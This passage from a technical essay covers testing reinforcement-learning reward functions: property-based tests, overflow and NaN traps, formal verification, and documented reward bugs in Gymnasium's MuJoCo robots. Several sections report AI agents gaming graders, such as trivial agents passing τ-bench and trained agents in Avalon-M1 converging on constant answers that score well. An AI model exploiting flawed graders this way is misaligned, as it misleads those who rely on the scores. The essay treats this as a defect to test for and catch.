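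The first failure is usually hard to read. It might involve two episodes of a dozen steps each, full of numbers like −7 and 9. Hypothesis then shrinks the input by trying shorter lists and numbers closer to zero. For this bug it should arrive at something like

```
start = 0, a = [(0, 0)], b = [(0, 1)], discount = 1.0
```

Both episodes last one step and give no reward. They differ only in that the second ends in a state with potential 1, so the input comes close to identifying the bug. After shrinking, Hypothesis runs the test once more on the final input to display the failure.

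The discount of 0.5 is there for another bug. Someone might write Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and forget the γ, and with a discount of 1 nobody could tell the difference. With 0.5 the potentials in the middle of an episode no longer cancel, and the test fails on episodes of two or more steps. (A computer can halve these numbers without rounding them, so the test can demand exact equality. With 0.99 it would need a small tolerance.)

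### The chance of missing a bug

If a bug affects a share p of the inputs, one random test misses it with probability 1 − p. For n independent tests the probabilities multiply, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

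If a bug affects a fraction p of inputs, it takes about 3/p tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, which is 300 tests when p is 1%. Hypothesis runs 100 tests by default, and its `max_examples` setting can raise that number. Tests of a reward formula take microseconds, so there is little reason not to raise it.

The share p depends on the generator as much as on the bug. Suppose a building has 100 exits and the programmer gave just one of them a nonzero potential. If each test picks two exits at random, exactly one of them is the faulty exit about 2% of the time, and 100 tests miss the bug with a probability of 14%. A loop that compares every other exit with the first takes 99 tests and is certain to find the bug, so a loop is better than random sampling when the list of inputs is short.

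Sometimes p is zero and more tests don't help. KernelBench, a benchmark in which AI systems write fast programs for graphics processors, checks each program on random inputs against a correct version. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that for some tasks the correct output barely depends on the input. One task asks for relu(x − 2), which is x − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every x lies between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, and a program that returns only zeros passes. The input generator also varied only the numbers in each array, never the array's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write more test cases, checked them by hand, and concluded that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

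Inputs were also the weak point in an experiment by Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*. They wrote rules for the simulated tools that AI agents use in benchmarks, such as a rule that a tool may add data to a phone plan only if the line is active. They then planted defects in the tools and ran a checker that tried a handful of inputs per rule, taken from values in the simulated database. The checker missed most of the defects. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, a rule covered the defect but no input revealed it. The checker used far fewer inputs than a typical Hypothesis run, so its miss rate doesn't carry over, but a good property clearly also needs inputs that can reveal violations. It helps to look at what the generator produces, and Claessen and Hughes built a way to do this into QuickCheck.

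### A test that repeats the mistake

The easiest property to write for the shaping bonus is also useless:

```python
@given(points, points, st.booleans(), discounts)
def test_bonus_matches_formula(here, there, ended, discount):
    assert bonus(here, there, ended, discount) == discount * there - here
```

This test passes on the faulty function, for any number of inputs, because it contains the same formula with the same omission. Worse, it fails on the correct function. It could catch a later mistake in one of the two copies, but it can't show whether the original formula was right. People write such tests by working from what the code does, when they should work from its purpose.

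The two-episode test follows from the purpose of shaping, which is to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Someone can write the test without having heard of Grześ's condition, as long as they generate episodes that end in different places. The shrunken counterexample then leads them to the condition.

A property doesn't have to describe the whole answer. The sorting example in the Hypothesis manual checks that the result is in order and contains the same set of elements as the input, and neither check depends on how the sorting works. But a set ignores repetitions, so a function that turned the list 1, 1 into the list 1 would pass. Comparing the number of times each element appears would catch this error.

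Another source is a slower or simpler program that does the same job. In slides titled *Quick Check*, Claessen and Hughes compare a compact factorial function with a naive one. The compact version multiplies the numbers from 0 to n instead of from 1 to n, so it returns 0 for an input of 1. QuickCheck reports this on its first test. The comparison works because the naive version is structured differently, so it is unlikely to contain the same mistake. For shaping, the simpler program is the reward without any bonus.

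### The agent that does nothing

A policy that does nothing should score about zero, and testing for this takes hardly any knowledge of the task. The value of the test became clear with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades a conversation by comparing the company's database at the end with the state it should be in. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as refunding a nonrefundable ticket, and for these the database should stay unchanged.

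An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark came out, passed 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which printed the entire database in reply to every request, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because a few tasks also require specific text in the reply.

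The test would have caught the problem almost immediately. With 38% of airline tasks affected, a random sample of ten would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.62¹⁰). Ten shop tasks would miss it 54% of the time, but a do-nothing agent costs so little to run that it can be tested on every task. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark authors accordingly includes reporting a trivial agent's score.

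The τ-bench grader did what its authors described, so this was a specification error. They wanted the agent to look up the ticket, recognize the rule and decline, but they rewarded an unchanged database. Type, unit and exhaustiveness checks could not have found the error. Checking a property can find it if the property comes from what the author wants rather than from what the code computes.

Outright implementation errors produce the same symptom. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to summarize a book chapter but stopped after reading the file. The grader gave the empty submission full marks even though its own validity check had marked it invalid. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) is a simulated medical database in which AI systems look for drug targets. According to its prompt, running out of turns without submitting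 anything "scores nothing", but the scorer treats a missing submission as an empty one. In the version of the task with no targets to find, an empty list is a sensible answer worth 15 points, and six of the eight episodes that earned those points had submitted nothing. Separate cases for an empty list and a missing submission would have forced the programmer to decide how to score each.

Agents in training learn to exploit such a gap. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of AI agents on 147 kinds of task and had to repair 16 of them because a constant answer earned much of the score. In one task, the agents wrote a graphics driver that had to compile small programs called shaders, and the correct result in 93% of the visible compilation tests was a failure. Drivers that compiled nothing scored up to 0.76, while the best genuine driver scored 0.37. In another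 task, printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best genuine score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended at exactly that score. Many attempts with exactly the same score usually indicate this problem, so Zarov and colleagues searched for such clusters. They also added tests to check that every trivial program scores about zero, whether it always passes, always fails or prints nothing.

Random answers are as trivial as constant ones, but one of their graders would have rewarded them. It multiplied the share of valid cases that a program accepted by the share of invalid cases that it rejected. This gives 1 × 0 = 0 for a program that accepts everything, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one that flips a coin. They estimated that a coin flipper would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly working reference program. Youden's J, which adds the two shares and subtracts 1, gives 0 for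 both trivial programs and 1 for a perfect one.

A grader that always returned zero would pass all of these tests, so they need to be paired with tests that should produce high scores. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks from India, includes scripted agents that know the right answers and should score 1.00, and agents that read nothing and should solve at most 25% of tasks. The limit is above zero because the most common answer is sometimes correct. Zero would also be the wrong limit for the walking robot Ant, because its reward includes a bonus for staying upright. The useful test for Ant compares two scripted policies, and it would have flagged the weights that gave 1 per step for standing still and 0.5 for walking.

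## A landing force so large that it counted as zero

Scripted agents reveal only the gaps their authors think of. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, ran a search that found a gap nobody had thought of. He was evolving programs to control the brakes that stop a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and a computer sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

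This was evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, so each program received a fitness score instead of a reward. Programs with better scores were more likely to pass on altered or recombined copies of themselves to the next generation. A bug in the score does similar harm in both methods, because both favor whatever scores well.

Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. Some programs braked so violently that the force on the plane's hook was too large for the computer to store and overflowed to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, so these programs received perfect scores.

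*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) gives the scoring rules for a published version of the experiment. A program incurred penalties if the plane ran past 335 metres, if the force on the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons (kN), if the pilot felt more than 2.8 g, or if the hook pulled harder than the airframe could bear. The score was the sum of these penalties, so a perfect program scored zero. In that version, the best of 80 evolved programs still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, so near-perfect scores right away were a good reason to be suspicious.

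Lehman and colleagues don't explain how a plane with no force on it stopped. Under the 1998 rules, such a plane would have run off the end and incurred a penalty. A plane with the highest permitted energy, 88.1 million joules, needs an average braking force of at least 263 kN to stop within 335 metres. Presumably the force was zero only at some moments, or only in the figure used for scoring, while the simulated plane still slowed down.

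### Wraparound, infinity and NaN

A 16-bit integer has 65,536 possible values. If they run from 0 to 65,535, adding 1 to the highest gives 0, like an odometer rolling over. If the type also allows negative numbers, the values run from −32,768 to 32,767, and a result just above the maximum becomes a large negative number. Floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, become infinity when a result is too large to represent.

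| True value | 16-bit integer, no negatives | 16-bit integer with negatives | 16-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | −25,536 | 40,000 |
| 65,536 | 0 | 0 | infinity |
| 70,000 | 4,464 | 4,464 | infinity |

Lehman and colleagues call their anecdote "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane", but rolling over to zero is what integers do. The simulator probably stored the force, or something the force depended on, as an integer. (Floating-point overflow can also lead to a zero, because any finite number divided by infinity is 0, but that isn't rolling over.)

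Python's own integers grow as needed, but the integers in NumPy arrays have a fixed size and wrap without any message. Python's floating-point numbers reach about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and applying the exponential function three times, starting from 2, is enough to pass that limit. According to Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, the evolved programs could always multiply and divide, and in some runs they could also use the exponential function.

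NaN, the result of an undefined operation, is never larger than, smaller than or equal to any number. Python's `max` keeps its first argument unless a later one is larger, so `max(0, nan)` gives 0 but `max(nan, 0)` gives NaN. This affects clipping, which means replacing any value outside fixed limits with the nearest limit:

| Code that clips x to between −10 and 10 | Result if x is NaN |
|---|---|
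| `max(-10, min(10, x))` | 10 |
| `min(10, max(-10, x))` | −10 |
| `max(min(x, 10), -10)` | NaN |

All three lines give the same result for every ordinary number, but the top one turns an undefined reward (NaN) into the highest available reward. The clipping functions in NumPy and PyTorch return NaN, which at least leaves the problem visible.

### Errors, assertions and extreme inputs

The weakest defense is checked arithmetic, which reports an error when a result is out of range. Java's `Math.multiplyExact` does this for integers, and NumPy's `seterr` can make floating-point overflow and undefined operations raise errors. Rust's `checked_mul` returns a sum type with one case for a result and another for an overflow, so exhaustiveness checking forces the programmer to handle both.

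Checked arithmetic would have exposed Feldt's overflow the first time it happened. But a programmer who caught the error and returned a default score of 0.0, as many graders do, would have recreated the bug, because zero was the perfect score.

An assertion states what must be true at some point in the program and stops the run if it isn't. It can reject results that are legal as arithmetic but make no sense as rewards. The wording needs care because of NaN:

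```python
assert 0 <= reward <= 100          # stops on NaN

if reward < 0 or reward > 100:     # lets NaN through
    raise ValueError("reward out of range")
```

A range check would not have helped Feldt, since zero lies within any sensible range for a force. A better assertion would check that the energy a plane loses while braking roughly equals the force multiplied by the distance. It would fail if a plane slowed down with no force on it. However, Python skips assertions when a program runs with the `-O` option.

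Checked arithmetic and assertions catch a bad number only when it occurs, which may be days into training. Generated tests can find the bug before training if they include extreme inputs. For the brakes, they might check that more pressure never produces less force. Wraparound violates this rule whenever it lowers the force. A test for a force of exactly zero would rarely detect wraparound, because only about one value in 65,536 wraps to zero.

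The inputs should cover everything the trained system can output, including values that no sensible system would choose. The simulator would probably have passed if Feldt had tested it only with realistic brake pressures. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar oversight in a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed.

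Feldt later used evolutionary search to find bugs on purpose. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) presents a prototype that searches for tests that reveal faults. In a case study, it found faults in both a program and its specification.

### Every distance from 0 to 10 metres

Interval analysis covers all inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. The reciprocal of a range from a to b, with a above zero, runs from 1/b to 1/a.

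The delivery robot's bonus, for example, is 1/d, where d is a distance between 0 and 10 metres. Because d can be zero, the bonus has no upper bound and the analysis reports a possible division by zero. If the engineer changes the formula to 1/(d + 0.01), the denominator runs from 0.01 to 10.01 and the bonus from about 0.0999 to 100.

A bound on the reward also bounds the return. With rewards of at most 100 and γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000. With γ = 0.999 it could reach 100,000, which is more than a 16-bit floating-point number can hold.

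The analysis can overestimate a range when a variable appears twice. For d/(d + 0.01), it divides a range of 0 to 10 by a range of 0.01 to 10.01 and gets 0 to 1,000, although the true value never reaches 1. The 1,000 comes from using a distance of 10 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator. Rewriting the formula as 1 − 0.01/(d + 0.01), where d appears once, gives the correct range.

Refinement types are stronger still, because they make such ranges part of a program's types. A refinement type is an ordinary type plus a condition on its values. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the bonus looks like this:

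```dafny
type Distance = d: real | 0.0 <= d <= 10.0
type Bonus = r: real | 0.0 <= r <= 100.0

function Nearness(d: Distance): Bonus {
  1.0 / (d + 0.01)
}
```

The verifier must prove that the result always fits `Bonus` and that every caller passes a number that fits `Distance`. If the code used `1.0 / d`, the verifier would report the division by zero. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that automatic solvers do much of the proving, but programmers often have to supply hints that require some training in logic. Dafny also models training code slightly inaccurately, because its `real` type represents exact numbers and training code rounds.

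Python's `float` type includes zero, negative numbers, infinity and NaN, so a function annotated as taking and returning a `float` may receive or return any of them. A programmer can attach a range to the type with `Annotated`, but the usual type checkers don't enforce it.

The bound of 100 also assumes that d is never negative. If a noisy sensor reports a distance of −0.01 metres, the denominator is zero again, so an assertion should check each reading as it comes in.

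A bounded reward can still be a bad one. The new formula gives a robot 100 per step for waiting at the door, so loitering yields a higher return than before, about 8,660 over 200 steps.

### A driving reward checked before training

Some researchers have verified a complete reward function before using it. In *MOVEMO* (2018), Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues wrote the reward for a simulated racing car as six state machines with 21 states in total. One machine tracked the car's speed and rewarded it differently on straight roads and in curves. They then ran UPPAAL, a model checker that explores every state a model can reach and tests a rule in each one. If a rule fails, UPPAAL shows the events that led to the failure.

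A small example in the paper proves that a reward is always either 1 or −1. For the racing car, the rules were about signs, because the team had decided that good states should earn positive rewards and bad ones negative. They give two examples:

- On a straight road, if the speed is more than 10 km/h from its target, the reward for speed is negative.
- If the car is undamaged, in the centre of a straight road and within 10 km/h of its target speed, the total reward is positive.

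They report that such checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward, but don't count the mistakes. The car took an average of 2.1 hours to learn to complete 20 laps alone, compared with 3.4 hours under an earlier reward formula. The faster learning isn't evidence for verification, because the new reward also covered more goals. With other cars on the track, the advantage shrank to about an hour out of 13, and the car spent more of its time stuck.

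The formal versions of both rules differ from the English ones. The formula for speed covers only a car that is too slow. With a target of 100 km/h, a car at 150 km/h could earn a positive reward without breaking the formal rule. The other formula, as printed, applies only when the speed error is below 10 km/h and the car is more than 10 km/h below its target. If "speed error" means the distance from the target, no car can meet both conditions, so the rule holds no matter what the reward is. The printed formula may just contain a misprint.

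Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the same problem in proofs written by AI. A language model had to formalize a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable.

Mallozzi and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between the model they checked and the code that runs. They tried to close it by automatically translating the model into a Java program that monitors the car and issues the rewards. The guarantee therefore depends on the translation and on how accurately the model represents the track. To keep the number of states finite, they gave each signal fixed limits and checked it at regular steps, but the simulated car's speed and position vary smoothly. Checking the delivery robot only at 0.5 metres, 1.5 metres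 and so on would suggest that 1/d never exceeds 2, although it does at any distance below 0.5 metres.

### What a proof costs in 2026

Proofs about software have been rare mainly because they took so much work. According to Dafny, the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, take eight times as many lines as the compiler. Tolmach and Klaus add that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C, needed years of expert work on its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof a language model writes, and the model can try again.

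That change is well under way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. They are too long for a person to review, but a proof checker called Rocq can check them.

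EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply only to 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one kind of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The last item is useful for rewards, because an engineer can write the permitted range as an assertion and ask for a proof that it never fails. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Claude turned existing tests, which run a library on many generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. The bugs it found included a counter that could drop below its minimum, which is wraparound in the other direction, and another bug that took an input of about 64 megabytes to trigger.

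A ten-line reward formula should be much easier to verify than a decompression library. But most reward code calls NumPy or a neural network, and a proof would need a description of how those behave. Someone also has to specify what the reward code should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that startups are building AI systems to verify software in hours or days instead of years, but only after someone has written such a specification.

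An experiment by Anthropic suggests that bugs are easier to find when the intended rule is stated. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found 8 when it had to work out the intended rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. The gap would probably be smaller for someone who had to list all the rules without knowing where the bugs were, because knowing which rule the code broke is a big hint.

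Making proofs easier to produce hasn't closed the gap between formal models and running code either. FlashProve, a system for proving which language model wrote a reply, exists as a paper, a protocol with machine-checked proofs, and running code. Its developers don't promise that the three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

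### Why clipping is not enough

Many engineers would skip the proofs and clip the reward. Clipping takes one line and, if that line handles NaN, keeps the reward within a fixed range for every input.

Clipping doesn't help with wraparound, though. Feldt's force was already zero when it reached the score, and clipping doesn't change zero. With infinity, clipping can make matters worse. The delivery robot's original bonus of 1/d eventually causes NaNs throughout the learner's arithmetic, and someone notices. If the engineer clips the reward at 1,000, training runs smoothly, but every step within a millimetre of the door earns a reward of 1,000, ten times the bonus for a delivery, so the robot has an incentive to stay there.

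Tighter limits cause a different problem, because they also change rewards that were correct. Suppose the robot is stuck in an alley. It can scrape along the wall, with five collisions at 5 points each, and then deliver the parcel for 100. Or it can tip over immediately, for a penalty of 50. Leaving out discounting and the bonus for nearness, the returns are:

| Behavior | Engineer's rules | Each reward clipped to between −10 and 10 |
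|---|---|---|
| Five collisions, then a delivery | −25 + 100 = **75** | −25 + 10 = −15 |
| Tipping over immediately | −50 | **−10** |

Bold marks the behavior that training would favor. Clipping leaves the small collision penalties unchanged but shrinks the delivery reward and the fall penalty to a fraction of their original size, so the robot learns to throw itself over.

Engineers have good reason to want smaller rewards, since learning algorithms often work poorly with very large ones. In this example, dividing every reward by 10 puts them all between −10 and 10 and keeps delivery ahead, at 7.5 against −5. An infinite reward would still be infinite after the division, so the formula needs its own bound first.

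## Reward defects in a standard set of robot simulations

Gymnasium includes eleven simulated robots that run on MuJoCo, a physics engine. One of them is Ant, the four-legged robot whose reward formula mixes forces with torques. The first versions of these robots appeared in Gym in 2016. According to the Farama Foundation, researchers have since used them in hundreds if not thousands of papers, mostly to compare learning algorithms, so an error in one of their rewards can distort many comparisons.

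Version 5 of Gymnasium's MuJoCo robots, released with Gymnasium 1.0 on October 8, 2024, corrected three errors in the rewards and three in the logs, even though Towers and colleagues call Gymnasium's built-in environments well-tested. The logs are the entries in `info` where the simulator records positions and the separate terms of the reward. Learning algorithms normally ignore them, so a wrong log doesn't change what the robot learns, but it can mislead the person training it.

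| Defect before version 5 | Environments | Error in |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus paid to a fallen robot | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | reward |
| Contact cost always zero | Humanoid; also Ant and HumanoidStandup with some simulator versions | reward |
| Distance measured before the robot moved | Reacher, Pusher | reward |
| Contact cost logged as control cost | Ant | log |
| Control cost logged without its weight | Reacher, Pusher | log |
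| Position logged one simulation step late | Ant, Humanoid | log |

The version histories show when each error ended, but not when most began. Version 4 dates from 2022, so each error lasted at least two years. Some are still in use because Gymnasium gives an environment a new version number whenever its behavior changes and keeps old versions so that people can reproduce earlier results. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* recommends version 5 because it has the fewest bugs, but anyone comparing a new algorithm with a published result may need the faulty reward.

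### A bonus for falling over

Hopper, Walker2d (a flat, two-legged robot) and Ant receive a bonus of 1 for every step on which they are healthy, and Humanoid receives 5. Hopper is healthy while its torso stays above 0.7 metres and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Farama Foundation's *Hopper* reports that the code gave the bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* lists the same bug. By default an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the bug added one extra bonus per fall.

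This was an implementation error, because an earlier edition of Farama Foundation's *Hopper* already described the bonus as a reward for healthy steps. The same behavior is a deliberate default in CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The task gives a reward of 1 even on the step when the pole falls, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* mention a new option that turns this off.

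One extra bonus makes little difference to a trained value function. At γ = 0.99, the survival bonus alone makes staying upright worth 100, and the bug makes a fall worth 1 instead of 0, so the gap shrinks from 100 to 99. The bug matters more at the start of training, when the value function predicts roughly zero everywhere. The target for a healthy step is then 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, and with the bug the target for a fall is also 1, so the earliest updates don't separate the two. This may be why the Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the correction, though its announcement gives no figures.

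Neither nominal types nor unit types would have helped, because the bonus was a valid reward in points but was given at the wrong time. Exhaustiveness checking might have prompted the right decision. If the robot's condition were a sum type with the cases `Healthy` and `Fallen`, the author would have had to specify a bonus for `Fallen`, and few people would choose 1. A property-based test could check that the bonus is zero whenever an episode terminates. Before version 5, the simulator didn't log the reward terms separately for Hopper and Walker2d, so the tester would first have had to subtract the other terms from the total to get the bonus.

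### Distances from before the move

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Pusher, a larger arm has to push a cylinder to a goal. Both simulations subtract reward in proportion to distance. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reacher* and *Pusher*, the distance terms used the state before the physics step and now use the state after it. Unlike the late positions in Ant's and Humanoid's logs, this defect changed the reward.

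Suppose Reacher's fingertip is 10 cm from the target and a good action brings it to 8 cm. The distance term should be −0.08, but the old code returned −0.10, whatever the arm did. The action affected only the next reward. Writing g(s) for the distance term in state s, an episode of T steps gave

old return = g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹g(s_{T−1})

correct return = g(s₁) + γg(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹g(s_T)

and therefore

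old return = g(s₀) + γ × correct return − γᵀg(s_T)

The policy has no control over the starting distance g(s₀). When γ = 0.99, the factor γ makes distance count 1% less relative to the control cost. The last term cancels the final position's contribution to the return, so the policy gets no reward for having the arm near the target on step 50, when a Reacher episode ends. That effect disappears if the learner treats the time limit as a truncation. The bug should therefore have done little harm, and the Farama Foundation describes Pusher's training results in versions 4 and 5 as close.

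Unit types would have accepted the old code, because both distances are in metres. Nominal types could have caught the bug only if the programmer had given the states before and after the step different types. The Gymnasium 1.0 release notes describe an experimental interface that passes both states to the reward function, as `state` and `next_state`, but the two have the same type, so a type checker would still accept the wrong one.

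A test can find the error easily. Reacher's observation includes the horizontal and vertical distance from fingertip to target after the step, and the reward should match it:

```python
@given(seeds, torques)
def test_reward_uses_the_new_position(seed, action):
    env.reset(seed=seed)
    obs, reward, *_ = env.step(action)
    distance = np.linalg.norm(obs[8:10])
    effort = np.sum(np.square(action))
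    assert np.isclose(reward, -distance - 0.1 * effort)
```

Here `seeds` and `torques` are Hypothesis strategies for starting positions and actions. The test would have failed on the old version as soon as an action moved the fingertip noticeably closer or farther away.

### Five years of missing contact forces

The missing contact cost is the best documented of the six defects, because users kept reporting it. In June 2019, the GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 numbers in Ant's observation were always zero. Those numbers were the contact forces, which should not all be zero when a robot is standing on the ground. Others found the same problem in Humanoid and traced it to MuJoCo 2.0. The reward used the same forces, so the rewards for Ant and Humanoid depended on which MuJoCo version was installed.

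A Gym developer proposed staying with the older MuJoCo. In the discussion below pratikac's report, one user asked whether papers that had used MuJoCo 2.0 were still trustworthy. Another replied that comparing algorithms within one version was as valid as before, but that comparing results across versions was pointless. The first user still worried that one algorithm might outperform another under MuJoCo 2.0 but do worse than it under the older version.

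The zero contact forces had persisted or returned by February 2022, when JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, reported running ten million steps with random actions without seeing a nonzero contact force. By then, Gym's instructions told people to install a MuJoCo version that had the problem. JamesKCS posted a short script that recorded the minimum and maximum of every number in the observation, and with MuJoCo 1.5 it showed forces from −1 to 1.

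Version 4, released later that year with a new connection to the simulator, restored the forces for Ant only as an option and left the contact cost off by default. A discussion from December 2022, copied in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, explains why. The developers had compared Ant with and without contact forces in its observation and seen worse performance with them. But the runs with forces also subtracted the contact cost from the reward, so the two returns measured different things. A maintainer agreed that the justification had been wrong and apologized. At that point the maintainers planned only to document the difference, without releasing a version 5.

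In version 4 of the Humanoid simulation, the contact cost was always zero, according to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*. Version 5 restored the cost more than five years after the bug was first reported.

The developers observed that Ant learned successfully without the forces. This is because the forces have little weight in the reward. Ant's simulator clips each force and torque to between −1 and 1, then multiplies the sum of their squares by 0.0005. With the 78 values in version 5, the penalty can't exceed 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step, compared with a survival bonus of 1. Still, the Farama Foundation warns against comparing training results between versions 3 and 4 for Ant and the humanoids, though it considers the other robots' results comparable.

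(The forces also took up space in the observation. Version 5 removed values that are always zero from the observations of Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup, a task in which the humanoid has to get up off the floor. According to the Farama Foundation, training became 5–7% faster, but this gain came from shorter observations and not from a better reward.)

### Wrong numbers in the logs

In the Ant simulation, the logged control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead. This could happen only when the contact cost was switched on, because otherwise there was no contact cost to log.

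In Reacher and Pusher, the log left out the control cost's weight of 0.1, so the logged cost was ten times too high. If Reacher applies its full torque of 1 at both joints, the sum of squares is 2 and the cost is 0.2, but the log showed 2. Someone who used the log to balance the reward terms would have concluded that effort was penalized far too heavily and lowered a weight that was fine, turning the logging error into a reward error.

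The third error is the least worrying. Ant and Humanoid logged a position called `xpos`, which is one simulation step behind the joint positions in `qpos`. A simulation step in Ant lasts 0.01 seconds, so a robot walking at 1 metre per second was 1 cm ahead of its logged position.

### The four checks applied to the six defects

Ordinary type annotations would have caught none of the six defects, because every value involved was a number of the expected type. The verdicts below come from analyzing the documented defects, not from an experiment, and they assume that the programmer had already set up suitable types and units.

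| Defect | Nominal types | Unit types | Exhaustiveness | Property-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus after a fall | no | no | prompts a decision, if health is a sum type | yes: no bonus on termination |
| Contact cost always zero | no | no | no | only if it demands a nonzero cost somewhere |
| Distance measured too early | only with separate types for before and after | no | no | yes: reward matches the new observation |
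| Contact cost logged as control cost | yes, if each cost and log entry has its own type | no: both are in points | no | yes, with the option on: logged terms add up to the reward |
| Control cost logged without its weight | yes, if effort and cost have different types | yes: squared torque isn't in points | no | yes: logged terms add up to the reward |
| Position logged late | only with separate types for old and current positions | no | no | yes: log matches the observation |

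Unit types catch one of the six defects. They might also have caught one in AntMaze, a related task in which Ant has to reach a goal in a maze. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for the library that contains AntMaze describe a distance check that omitted the factor `maze_size_scaling`, so the ant could start in a position where the episode was already over. If that factor converts maze cells to metres, as its name suggests, a checker with separate units for cells and metres would have rejected the comparison.

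The much better results in the column for property-based tests benefit from hindsight, because each rule was easy to think of once the bug was known. The more useful rules are those someone might have written without knowing about any particular bug. A good candidate is the rule that the logged terms add up to the reward, which covers two of the defects and would apply to any reward that is a sum. The test has to run under different settings, because the mix-up in Ant's log didn't show under the default ones.

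Testers can also find a bug without knowing about it in advance by comparing two programs that should agree. Gymnasium has two versions of a component that rescales rewards before they reach the learner, one for a single simulation and one for many at once. In April 2026, the Farama Foundation fixed the second version to work identically to the first. A test that fed both the same random rewards would have shown the difference.

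The documentation is a less reliable source of rules. The older Hopper page gave the forward reward as the position before the action minus the position after it, which is negative when the robot hops forward. The same page said that hopping forward earns a positive reward. The text of the Farama Foundation's Pusher documentation describes a penalty for the distance between fingertip and cylinder, but the formula uses the distance between fingertip and goal. A test based on either formula would fail on correct code, and the tester might then introduce a bug to make it pass.

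Version 5 also corrected two errors in the robots themselves. Pusher's cylinder had been lighter than air, which became a problem when MuJoCo 3 appeared. Walker2d had a friction of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right. No check on the reward would find these errors, and a unit checker would accept any density in kilograms per cubic metre. But both of Walker2d's legs move in the same plane, so swapping the left leg's position and torques with the right's should leave the robot's motion unchanged. Testing that could have revealed the difference in friction.

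### Testing that a term is ever active

The always-zero contact cost would pass nearly every check that a careful programmer might add. Zero is within any sensible range for a cost, and it satisfies the rule that a harder collision never raises the reward. Testing the formula separately with made-up forces would also give the right cost, because the fault lay in the forces that the simulator supplied.

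A test has to run the real simulator and require that each term of the reward is nonzero at some point:

```python
import gymnasium as gym

TERMS = ["reward_survive", "reward_forward",
         "reward_ctrl", "reward_contact"]

def test_every_term_is_active():
    env = gym.make("Ant-v5")
    env.action_space.seed(0)
    env.reset(seed=0)
    largest = dict.fromkeys(TERMS, 0.0)
    for _ in range(10_000):
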